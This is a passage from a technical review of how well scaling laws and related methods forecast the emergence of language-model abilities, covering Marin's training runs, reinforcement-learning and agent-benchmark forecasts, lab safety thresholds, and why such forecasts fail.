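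Li and Liu's own method halved the average error to 0.009 nats. It combines a scaling law with TabPFN, a general-purpose model that fills in missing values in a table after seeing some completed rows. But its error grew from about 0.005 nats at the two smaller budgets to 0.032 at 10^23 FLOPs. Li and Liu also made this comparison after the results of all seven runs were known.

### Delphi's test scores

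Marin used the same series to forecast MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K scores. Below about 10^21 FLOPs, the Delphi models scored near chance on these tests, so Marin extrapolated smoother measures. It used the log-probability of each answer option for MMLU and the loss per byte for the other two tests. It then converted these measures into scores with a sigmoid fitted to models outside the series.

Marin's forecast is closer to a forecast of emergence than OpenAI's was, because Marin's own small models could score at chance. But the outside models had to be good enough at the tasks to show where scores start to rise. The small Delphi models' scores alone predict larger models' scores poorly. On GSM8K, van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a standard scaling law to only those scores, and its prediction for the largest model was 13 points below the actual score of 25.9%.

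The evidence is also weaker for the score forecasts than for the loss forecast. Marin's model card describes only the loss forecast as preregistered, and the projected scores are in a separate post.

### The 129-billion-parameter run

In spring 2026 Marin launched a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active for each token. Compute depends on the active parameters, so training on 1 trillion tokens took about 10^23 FLOPs, as much as the largest Delphi model. Marin preregistered a loss of 2.252, and the final loss was lower, according to Backlist's *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (2026), a summary of a post by Marin's co-founder Percy Liang. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, puts the result within 1% of the forecast. Together, these reports imply a final loss between about 2.23 and 2.25 nats.

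On the corrected Chinchilla curve, lowering a loss of 2.252 by 1% takes about 35% more compute, though the figure for Marin's recipe will differ. A 1% error in loss is still small compared with the uncertainty in most emergence forecasts. It is about 0.02 nats here, a fifth of the error that Snell and colleagues allowed in a successful forecast of an emergence point.

A new recipe can also make an older forecast out of date. Hall reports that this run's recipe has a theoretical speedup of 6.7 times over the Delphi recipe. Delphi models first scored above noise level on GSM8K at about 10^22 FLOPs. If the speedup were the same at smaller scales, and the same loss meant the same ability under both recipes, the new recipe would reach that point at about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOPs. A safety team relying on the Delphi figure would then expect the ability much too late.

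Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that another mixture-of-experts run also finished within 1% of its loss target. Marin trained this model, which has 67 billion parameters (2 billion active), on 10 trillion tokens. Its training text contained more code than the 129-billion-parameter model's, and code is easier to predict, so the two losses can't be compared directly.

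### The 535-billion-parameter run

Marin's largest run began in August 2026. The model has 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, and trained on 18 trillion tokens, using about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. Marin publicly forecast the model's loss on Paloma, a standard collection of texts from many sources, using runs about 300 times smaller.

Open Athena's announcement, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), calls the forecast a lower bound on performance because the team intended to keep improving the model during training. This makes the forecast less informative as a test. A worse result would count against it, but the team could attribute a better result to its improvements, even if the original forecast was much too low.

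Marin fitted the law

L = 1.5 + AC^(−α)

to four smaller runs. It repeated the fit at each stage of training, so that the loss of the large model a tenth of the way through, for example, would be predicted from the losses of the small models a tenth of the way through. Outsiders could therefore check the forecast long before the run ended.

Li and Liu compared the loss predicted by Marin's law with the actual loss at 14 checkpoints, the last 14.6% of the way through training. The predictions missed by 0.058 nats on average, or about 2.6% of the loss at the last checkpoint. Hall had written in early September that the run was "lining up with our predictions", which may be fair for a chart of the whole loss curve. But 0.058 nats is more than half of Snell and colleagues' tolerance for an emergence point, so an error of that size in the final loss could spoil a forecast of when an ability would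 appear. These early errors don't show how accurate the forecast of the final loss was, because the effects of the learning-rate schedule were still to come.

Li and Liu had fixed their own forecast on 25 August. They gave TabPFN the records of the four smaller runs and five measurements from the first 3.84% of the large run. Its average error on the same 14 checkpoints was 0.022 nats. Without the five measurements, the error was 0.079 nats, worse than Marin's. The advantage over Marin's forecast, which was made before training, therefore came from observing the start of the run.

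Li and Liu's 90% intervals contained all 14 results. This is weaker evidence of calibration than 14 independent results would be, because prediction errors at successive checkpoints of one run tend to go in the same direction. The intervals were also wide. For the end of training, they predicted a loss of 2.031 with an interval from 1.850 to 2.455, and the model's loss had already fallen to 2.25 at the last checkpoint they scored. They settled the scoring rules only after the first two results had arrived, but they didn't change the predictions.

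In Li and Liu's tests, adding measurements from the first 20% of a run improved the forecast for only four of the seven larger Delphi runs, although it reduced the average error over the rest of the run by 56%.

### Changes during the run and choices before it

The 535-billion-parameter model finished pretraining on 5 November, almost four weeks ahead of the announced date. Dial notes that during the run, Marin updated the mixture of training data, later moved to a second phase of data, and twice lengthened the passages the model processes at once. Comparing the final loss with the August forecast therefore tests those changes along with the scaling law. To separate their effects, a developer would need to forecast the effect of each change before making it, or train a smaller model with the same sequence of changes.

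Marin also chose a design it expected to be predictable. Dial explains that the two earlier mixture-of-experts models had trained stably, so a large departure from them would have needed a bigger advantage to justify losing that evidence. This was sensible for a team with one chance at a large run and a December deadline, but it makes Marin's errors a poor guide to how well developers can forecast a run with a very different architecture.

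Even with this caution, the Marin team found problems that a smooth loss curve could have hidden. In one small model, the largest spike in a gradient (the signal used to update the parameters) was about 6 times the median at the planned learning rate for the token embeddings. Raising that rate by 20% increased the largest spike to about 60 times the median, and raising it by 40% increased it to about 700 times. The team changed how it trained the embeddings. In another test, leaving out a penalty on large output values made the loss rise sharply, but only in models trained on far more data than usual for their size. A ladder of short runs would have missed this fault and given a wrong forecast for a long run.

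## Do forecasts hold for reasoning training and agents?

The methods described so far mostly predict what a model can do straight after pretraining. Developers now give models further training to reason at length and also connect them to tools, and both can raise scores without more pretraining compute. Researchers have forecast progress during this further training at up to two or three times the compute used to fit the forecast. Most early-2025 forecasts of agents' scores had proved too low by the end of that year. In nearly all these cases, some available models could already do part of the task.

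### What changes after pretraining

In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts problems, an automatic checker marks the answers, and the training algorithm makes successful attempts more likely. RL can take much less compute than pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that DeepSeek used 100,000 GPU-hours of RL for its reasoning model R1-Zero, or 3.75% of the compute used for pretraining. They also report that OpenAI increased RL compute more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. A scaling law based only on pretraining compute can't account for such an increase.

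An agent's performance also depends on the software around the model. An agent works through a task in many steps, running commands and reading the results, and the software determines which tools it has and how long it can continue. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple agent using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of 500 SWE-bench problems. It solved about 33%, while the best public agent using the same model solved 62%.

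Pretraining affects how much a model gains from RL. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human chess games, fine-tuned them to write out possible lines of play, and then applied RL on chess puzzles. Among models given the same amount of RL, pretraining loss predicted the final score well. Models pretrained on more data also gained more from each tenfold increase in RL compute. The researchers found a similar pattern in checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model.

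A forecast from pretraining loss can still hold after RL if the amount of RL stays the same. If developers increase RL as well, the forecaster needs a second scaling law for RL. A score near zero before RL is a poor predictor of the score afterwards, because on hard puzzles RL sometimes led the model to choose correct moves that it had almost never chosen before.

### The upper edge of scores at each level of compute

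Forecasts can allow for later training by predicting the best score that models with a given amount of pretraining reach after that training. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, do this with quantile regression. They fit a curve that should lie above 98% of the models, rather than through the middle of the data as in ordinary regression. A model one point above the curve adds 0.98 to the total error, and a model one point below it adds only 0.02. Minimizing the total error therefore places the curve so that only about 2% of the models are above it.

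The curve is a sigmoid in pretraining compute C:

score = y0 + L × σ(a + β log₁₀C).

σ is the same S-shaped function as in observational scaling laws, y0 is the score at very low compute, L is the height of the rise, and a and β set its position and steepness. The data cover about 5,000 models with existing scores, mostly from the public Open LLM Leaderboard, and 2,400 that the researchers tested themselves. To check whether the curves hold over time, they divided the leaderboard models into four periods ending in March 2025, fitted a curve to each period, and tested it on the next.

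| Benchmark | Upper edge at 10^24 FLOPs | Change over time |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 82.8% | Moved somewhat |
| BBH | 70.0% | Stable |
| MMLU-Pro | 56.3% | Stable |
| MATH, hardest level | 53.9% | Moved most |
| MuSR (multistep reasoning) | 53.5% | Stable |
| GPQA | 42.4% | Stable |

*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities — reproduction* independently reanalyzed the released scores and found the same six values and the same division into stable and moving curves.

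"Stable" means that the share of newer models below the curve was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. This test is lenient, since a curve still counts as stable with up to 4% of the newer models above it. Even a flat line that ignored compute missed the intended share by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the sigmoid.

The largest changes were in mathematics. In a separate analysis by model size, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the upper edge of scores for 13-billion-parameter models on the hardest MATH problems rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest dates in their data. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Longer pretraining may explain part of both increases, because this analysis holds model size constant but not compute. However, the compute-based curve for MATH also moved, so forecasts from an old curve can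 be far too low for models trained with newer methods.

The tests also compared old and new models only within the range of compute that both periods covered, so they show whether a curve stays accurate over time, but not whether it can predict the scores of larger models.

### Forecasting a reinforcement learning run

Khatri and colleagues forecast the RL stage itself. They fit the pass rate R to the RL compute C used so far:

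R(C) = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

R0 is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which half of the total gain has occurred, and B controls how steep the curve is. The researchers measured the pass rate every 100 training steps on 1,000 mathematics problems held out from the training set, with 16 attempts at each. They usually left out the first 1,500 GPU-hours because including them made the fits less stable.

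Their longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to the end, and they report that the later scores followed it closely. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended the curve to 45,000, again with a close match. The two curves were therefore extended to 2 and 2.8 times the RL compute used to fit them. Three runs of the same recipe suggested that the estimated ceiling is uncertain by about 2 percentage points.

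An earlier forecast would be much harder. Shen and colleagues point out that the ceiling can't be identified reliably until a run is long enough to approach it. In this made-up example, both curves start at 30% and have B = 1, but one has a ceiling of 60% and a midpoint of 10,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 90% and a midpoint of 21,000 GPU-hours.

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Pass rate with a 60% ceiling | Pass rate with a 90% ceiling |
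|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 35.2% |
| 4,000 | 38.6% | 39.6% |
| 50,000 | 55.0% | 72.3% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 79.6% |

The curves differ by at most 1 point up to 4,000 GPU-hours but by 22 points at 100,000. With the lower ceiling, the score rises by only 2.3 points in the second half of the run, so a forecast made halfway could be accurate simply because the score changes little after that.

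The ceiling also depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 also raised it, but slowed early progress. A forecast may not apply if the developer changes such settings.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested forecasts on other kinds of task in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics alone and, separately, on mathematics with some programming. They fitted curves to the first 200 steps and used them to forecast scores up to step 350, which takes nearly twice the compute. The forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average over all benchmarks, but much less reliable for programming and planning.

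The sigmoid and a straight line in log compute, which has no ceiling, often fitted the first 200 steps almost equally well, so the early data gave little indication of which to use. After step 200, the mathematics-only run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

None of this work forecasts emergence. The kind of RL that Khatri and colleagues used updates the model based on differences between better and worse attempts at a problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts fail. A model that never succeeds on any training problem therefore has no rising curve to extrapolate.

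### Dated forecasts for agents

Pimpale and colleagues forecast the best score that any model would reach by a given date. Their forecasts require no results from the future models, unlike the observational forecasts of GPT-4's agent scores. Of the six methods they compared, two predicted a benchmark score directly from release date or pretraining compute. The other four first predicted a general measure of ability, either the main component of a model's benchmark scores or its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers.

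They tested the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks by fitting older models and predicting newer ones. For the best models of each period, the typical (root-mean-square) errors were:

| Step in between | Starting from release date | Starting from compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5 points | 11.9 points |
| Elo rating | 9.5 points | 19.7 points |
| Main component of benchmark scores | 8.2 points | 10.5 points |

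The forecasts use release date and Elo because both are public for nearly all leading models. A fitted straight line predicts Elo from release date, and a fitted sigmoid predicts the benchmark score from Elo. Some of the test periods were only two months long, so the tests provide little evidence about accuracy a year ahead.

In February 2025 they published forecasts for January 2026 on three agent benchmarks. Cybench uses tasks from professional cybersecurity competitions. RE-Bench uses machine learning research problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and human expert-level work gets 1. One set of forecasts assumed a simple agent, and the other also used the best public results, which came from more elaborate software. The outcomes in the last column are from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

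| Benchmark | Forecast, simple agent | Forecast, best agents | Best result by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | – | 1.13 |

The forecast for the best agents was 6 points too high on SWE-bench Verified and 16 points too low on Cybench. The RE-Bench forecast was also well below the result, although that result covers only five of the seven tasks and may reflect different agent software.

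The simple-agent forecast for SWE-bench Verified is best compared with results from a similarly simple agent. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives every model the same minimal software, with a command line as its only tool. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, both from late 2025, scored 76.4%, which is 22 points above the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues' agent was slightly different, with three tools but a limit of 50 messages or 2 million tokens. GPT-5.2 averaged 2.09 million tokens per problem in Vals AI's tests, so that limit would have cut off some of its attempts. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged only half as many, so the token limit alone probably doesn't explain the gap.

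Benchmark scores can change a lot with the software used to run the test, even within one organization. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports that scores improved significantly in February 2026 after an upgrade to the agent, its environment and its token limits.

The longer-range forecasts were also mixed. Pimpale and colleagues expected the best agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and simple agents to reach it in January 2028. By 1 September 2026, ten models had passed 90% with Vals AI's minimal agent, led by Claude Opus 5 at 97%. This fits the first forecast's interval but is at least 16 months earlier than the second forecast. Pimpale and colleagues also expected a score of 1 on RE-Bench around December 2026, with an interval of almost eight years, from August 2025 to May 2033. The result came near the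 start of that interval.

Pimpale and colleagues warned that their forecasts might be too low, because they fitted them mostly to models from before the rise of reasoning training. The results are consistent with that explanation, though better agent software could also explain them. People who could take recent developments into account did no worse overall. In a survey of 421 forecasters, the median predictions for the end of 2025 were 88% on SWE-bench Verified, 62% on Cybench and 1.1 on RE-Bench. Some of the forecasters had already seen results from o3.

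Like the SWE-bench fine-tuning study, these forecasts concerned further improvement. When the survey began, the best scores were already 55%, 35% and 0.60.

### What safety policies rely on

OpenAI and Anthropic both set thresholds for dangerous abilities and plan stronger safeguards for models that reach them. Neither company bases its thresholds on a forecast of when an ability will emerge. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas, including biological and chemical capabilities. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability needs them during development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

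Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has a threshold for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic says in the policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, so forecasters have no fixed result to predict.

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research comes closest to using a forecast. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice its earlier rate, plausibly because of automation. This expectation concerns the overall pace of progress, not when a particular ability will appear. OpenAI has also prepared in advance, strengthening its safeguards in June 2025 as its models approached the High threshold for biology.

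Without reliable forecasts, safety depends on testing often enough. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a summary of Anthropic's February 2026 revision, describes risk reports every three to six months. The best Cybench score rose by 47 points in about a year. At a steady pace, it would rise 12 to 24 points between reports, so a team that tested only that often could miss when a model became dangerous. Testing only after a set increase in pretraining compute would be riskier, because RL and better agent software would not trigger a new test.

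RL forecasts might help a team decide when to test, but they have worked best on problems similar to those used in training. A dangerous ability may appear as a side effect of training on something else, and Cheng and colleagues found that these effects are hard to predict. The same mathematics training moved scores on many other tasks in opposite directions for Qwen and Gemma models.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. After this evidence and a security incident, OpenAI paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It also delayed its largest planned RL run to train and test at smaller scale first. OpenAI said the smaller runs, which resemble a model ladder, were meant to assess the models' behavior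 and check its safeguards. It gave no forecast of the large run's capabilities.

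## Why do forecasts fail, and how often?

Nobody knows how often forecasts of emergence fail, because researchers have made few of them and have tested them almost entirely on abilities that did emerge. The closest figure is for benchmark scores in general. In one large set of results, scores on 61% of tasks did not follow the smooth curve that forecasters usually extrapolate. Better measurement removes some of these failures. Others happen because identical training runs can turn out differently by chance, or because the small models used for the forecast were badly tuned.

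### How many tasks scale predictably?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the models that Gadre and colleagues had trained. Gadre and colleagues had forecast an average over 17 tasks on which a small model already beat chance. Lourie, Hu and Cho looked at all 46 tasks in the data, one at a time, and asked whether each score followed the same kind of exponential formula. Only 18 did, or 39%. They sorted the other 28 into five groups:

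| Group | What happens to the score as loss falls |
|---|---|
| Inverse | It gets worse |
| Nonmonotonic | It changes direction |
| Noisy | It improves, but very unevenly |
| Trendless | It shows no clear change |
| Breakthrough | It follows an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate |

The study made no forecasts, so the 39% figure describes the shape of the curves rather than how often forecasts succeed. The figure also depends on which models were tested. A task can look trendless because every model in the set is below the point where the ability emerges, and a breakthrough task can become fairly easy to forecast once its rise is under way. The researchers give no numerical cut-off for a good fit, so someone else might sort the borderline tasks differently. With only 46 tasks, the true share could be anywhere between about 26% and 54%, even if the tasks were a random selection from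 all possible tasks.

The choice of validation text, on which researchers measure the loss, can also reverse a conclusion. Models trained on different text need a common validation text to make their losses comparable. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on C4 with models trained on RedPajama. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, the RedPajama models appeared to improve sooner when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models appeared to improve sooner when it was computer code. On HellaSwag, both sets of models followed the same curve when the validation text was C4, but the C4 models seemed much better when it was code. Changing the validation text changed only the losses against which the test scores were plotted, while the models and their scores stayed the same.

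Average scores are easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, as Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) and Hu, Pan and colleagues both note. This is partly because errors on different tasks tend to cancel. If forecasts for 17 tasks each miss by about 5 percentage points in random directions, the forecast of their average will typically miss by only 1.2. But averaging can also hide emergence. If a model's score on one of the 17 tasks jumps from 25% to 85%, the average rises by about 3.5 points.

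### Which failures can better methods fix?

Some irregular curves result from how researchers ran the test. Lourie and colleagues (2025) compared ten tasks that also appear in a second project, DataDecide, which trained its own models on some of the same text. On CommonsenseQA, scores changed direction in the first project but followed a clean curve in the second. The projects used different prompts, model designs and numbers of answer options. BoolQ appeared to have no trend in DataDecide only because the models covered too narrow a range of losses. Lourie and colleagues left another task, Social IQa, out of their main analysis because the software used in the first project had contained wrong answers.

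Lourie and colleagues conclude that scaling laws for test scores are unreliable, with the caveat that this holds under current practice, and these cases support that caveat. All three researchers later helped develop NeuNeu, the neural network that forecast test scores more accurately than logistic curves did. Hu, Pan and colleagues report that the logistic curves' errors in that comparison were about four times as large on model families absent from the fitting data as on new runs of familiar models.

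Krajewski and colleagues dispute the pessimistic view more directly. They trained models with up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments. Their two-constant formula for accuracy missed by an average of 2.0 percentage points across twelve benchmarks, while a more flexible formula, which allows the curve to bend at one point, missed by 2.5. Each formula was more accurate on six of the twelve. The result is good evidence that careful, consistent training makes many scores predictable, but it has little bearing on emergence because the fits excluded runs that scored close to chance.

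Larger models did worse on the Hindsight Neglect task until GPT-4 reversed the trend. No formula fitted to past scores would have predicted a reversal like this.

### When chance decides whether a model learns

Forecasters usually train one model at each size, assuming that a second would score about the same. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* tested this assumption by training small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, from 200 random seeds at each size. The models were trained to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the models split into two groups, one that mostly succeeded and one that mostly failed.

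If most runs fail at one model size and most succeed at the next, a researcher with one run at each size will probably see a sudden jump in the score. In the experiment, the share of successful runs rose gradually over most of the range, but the researchers could draw either a smooth curve or an abrupt one by choosing particular seeds.

The one real threshold was between two and three layers. With width held fixed, no two-layer model learned to add the longer numbers, while some three-layer models did, though most three-layer runs still failed. A forecaster who saw only one failed three-layer run could not have told whether the model was too small or the run was unlucky.

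The runs still formed two groups when scored by a continuous metric, the loss on the worst token in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the split.

They found a similar split on MMLU. Pretraining a large model 80 times would cost too much, so they took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters, reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on mixtures of news and MMLU practice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When practice questions made up 5% of the text, most runs scored near zero. At 10%, some runs stayed near zero while others reached 25% or more. Above 20%, every run scored around chance or better. With the 1.5-billion-parameter version, every run reached that level at 10%.

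A score of zero on a four-option test means that a model does not answer with a valid letter. These runs therefore differed mainly in whether they had relearned the answer format, and the experiment is weaker evidence about their knowledge of the subjects. The result is still a problem for forecasts based on loss, because the loss on ordinary training text formed a single smooth cluster across seeds and did not reveal the split in MMLU scores.

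### A possible cause inside the network

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) investigated attention as a possible cause of such splits. Attention is the mechanism by which a transformer uses earlier tokens to predict the next one. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the resulting pattern is sparse if only a few tokens get most of the weight.

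One study tested Pythia models with 14 million to 410 million parameters, using ten seeds at each of five sizes. In one test, the prompt gave a sequence and then repeated it without its last item, which the model had to supply. Some of the smaller models never learned this. All ten models at 160 million parameters and all ten at 410 million did, but at different points in training, and larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the correct token stayed very low and then jumped between two consecutive checkpoints.

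To find what had changed, the researchers copied attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint into the one before it, without changing the weights. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, so the rest of the earlier network could evidently do the task when given the right attention patterns. This method explains emergence but can't predict it, because it needs a checkpoint that already has the ability.

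Experiments on artificial data suggest why abilities can take a long and unpredictable time to emerge. In one task, each cell in a row depends on three neighboring cells in the previous row. With 512 cells per row, models made no progress in 10,000 training steps. When the researchers pushed the attention heads towards the right cells, models began to learn almost at once. Finding a few relevant positions among many seems to be the hard part, and larger models may find them sooner because they have more attention heads.

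Baherwani and colleagues tested only simple abilities and models with fewer than 1 billion parameters. They also judged each ability by a single prompt, and found that an ability could emerge at different times on different prompts for the same task. A benchmark with thousands of questions would average over these separate jumps, so its score could rise more smoothly and vary less between seeds.

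### Why a forecast should be a probability

Suppose that models which learn a task score 80% and models which don't score 25%. In this made-up example, the chance of learning it rises with size:

| Model | Chance of learning the task | Average score over many runs | Chance that it is the first to succeed, with one run per size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10% | 30.5% | 10% |
| Medium | 50% | 52.5% | 45% |
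| Large | 90% | 74.5% | 40.5% |

With one run per size, the ability is almost as likely to first appear in the large model as in the medium one, even with the same training recipe. A perfect forecast of the medium model's average score would be 52.5%, which is 27.5 points away from every individual run. A more useful forecast would give a 50% chance of a score near 80% and a 50% chance of a score near 25%. A safety team could then prepare for the ability while knowing that it might not appear.

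*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* recommends forecasting both the probability that a training run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Both changed fairly gradually in the paper's experiments, so in principle a forecaster could extrapolate them from small models.

But estimating a probability takes many runs. If 5 of 10 seeds succeed, the true chance of success could be anywhere from about 19% to 81%. If none of 10 succeeds, it could still be as high as 26%. When no seed succeeds in any of the models tested, forecasters have no trend to extrapolate, just as when scores are flat. Extra seeds can improve forecasts even when researchers only average the results, as van Adrichem and colleagues found with their hinted scaling laws.

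### Badly tuned small models

A model ladder can give misleading forecasts even when there is little random variation. Lourie and colleagues (2026) fitted a scaling law for loss at four small model sizes and tested it on a model with 268 million parameters. They needed 256 combinations of training settings per size to get an accurate law, and even 16 were too few for a reliable one.

Small models need more searching because fewer combinations of settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best achievable loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Someone who tries four random combinations therefore has a 28% chance of finding a good one for the smaller model and a 73% chance for the larger.

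Equal tuning effort at every size thus tends to leave the smallest models furthest from their best, which makes the curve too steep. Suppose two models differ in compute by a fixed factor and, if well tuned, would have losses 1.0 and 0.8 nats above the floor. Increasing compute by the same factor again should bring the loss to 0.64 nats above the floor. If poor tuning leaves the smaller model at 1.1, the forecast becomes 0.58, and an ability that depends on loss will be predicted to emerge with less compute than it needs. Developers who start from a proven recipe should do better than random search, but their forecasts are still likely to err in the same direction.

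Other choices mattered less than the search. The way the researchers counted parameters made little difference. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of each run cut the squared error on the test model by 98%, but a rough law was visible without it.

Trying 256 combinations at each of the four sizes would take about a third of the compute of one run of a 1-billion-parameter model. By the researchers' figures, that run uses as much compute as 1,024 runs at 34 million parameters or 65,536 at 4 million.

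Even well-tuned small models can't support a very long extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues fitted the law repeatedly to independent samples of 128 runs. The fitted curves agreed near the data but had widely different floors, and the floor eventually dominates any forecast. Two made-up curves show what this means for emergence. Curve A is 1.8 + 1.2/C^0.15 and curve B is 2.0 + 1.0/C^0.195, where C is compute in multiples of the smallest model's.

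| Compute | Loss on curve A (nats) | Loss on curve B (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.000 | 3.000 |
| 10 | 2.650 | 2.638 |
| 100 | 2.401 | 2.407 |
| 10,000 | 2.101 | 2.166 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.951 | 2.068 |

Across models trained with up to 100 times the smallest model's compute, the two curves differ by at most 0.012 nats, which imperfect tuning could easily hide. If an ability emerges at a loss of 1.95 nats, curve A predicts that it will appear at about a million times the smallest model's compute, but curve B predicts that it never will, because its loss can't fall below 2.0.

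Lourie and colleagues met the same difficulty when they compared two places to put a transformer's normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network in a stable range. The harder-to-tune design appeared to win eventually if they assumed each design had its own floor, but never caught up if they assumed a shared one. They advise trusting a scaling law mainly near the data used to fit it.

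### Weaknesses in how researchers test forecasts

Most tests of emergence forecasting use abilities that have already emerged in larger models. This makes forecasts easy to check, but it favours methods biased towards predicting emergence. Always predicting that an ability would emerge soon would have worked respectably on the four benchmarks Snell and colleagues used. Van Adrichem and colleagues' main comparison likewise omits model families that never scored above zero.

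If researchers choose a forecasting method after seeing the actual result, each extra variant they try makes it more likely that one will succeed by chance. If a useless method has a 20% chance of landing within the allowed error, ten independent variants have an 89% chance of producing at least one success. This could have happened when Wu and Lo set their threshold by hand and when Xu and colleagues chose their clustering algorithm.

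In Howe's experiments on small networks that suddenly begin to generalize, one internal measurement seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. Howe then ran a stricter test, fixing the warning rule in advance and applying it to new runs, and the rule raised false alarms. The measurement had mostly been detecting changes Howe had made to the training, not the approach of the ability.

Short extrapolations are another weakness. The forecasts from PassUntil, Krajewski and colleagues' formula, and the reinforcement learning curves all extended to less than 7 times the compute used to fit them. Over so small an increase, simply assuming that performance stays the same can give a small error, so a study should report how much its method improves on that assumption.

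The shortage of negative cases, meaning abilities that do not emerge, is the biggest limit on what anyone can conclude. Suppose every current model is at chance on 100 abilities, and a method correctly predicts the emergence of every ability the next model will acquire, but also predicts the emergence of 30% of those it will not. The share of these predictions that are correct depends on how many of the 100 abilities will emerge.

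| Abilities that will emerge | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| 50 | 50 | 15 | 23% |
| 10 | 10 | 27 | 73% |
| 2 | 2 | 29 | 94% |

The first row shows a test on abilities already known to have emerged, where the method looks perfect. A developer deciding what to prepare for may be closer to the situation in the third row, where almost three quarters of the alarms are false. This many false alarms might be acceptable if each alarm leads only to an extra test, but not if it delays a release by months.

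To show with 95% confidence that a method's false-alarm rate is below 5%, it must be tested on about 59 negative cases, in which the ability does not emerge, and give no false alarms. Howe's final rule gave none in 33 runs where the ability was deliberately blocked, which supports an upper limit of about 9%, and only for one ability in very small models. The rate may also change with the training recipe. In Howe's earlier experiments, the forecaster tuned to give few false alarms was the one that stopped giving useful warnings when the training method changed.

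A forecast of emergence should name a scale, so an ability that is absent at that scale counts as a negative case even if it appears later. Any task on which a public model family stays at chance up to its largest member can therefore provide a negative test case with no new training, as long as the forecaster sees only the smaller members. Some of the trendless tasks in Lourie, Hu and Cho's collection may qualify.
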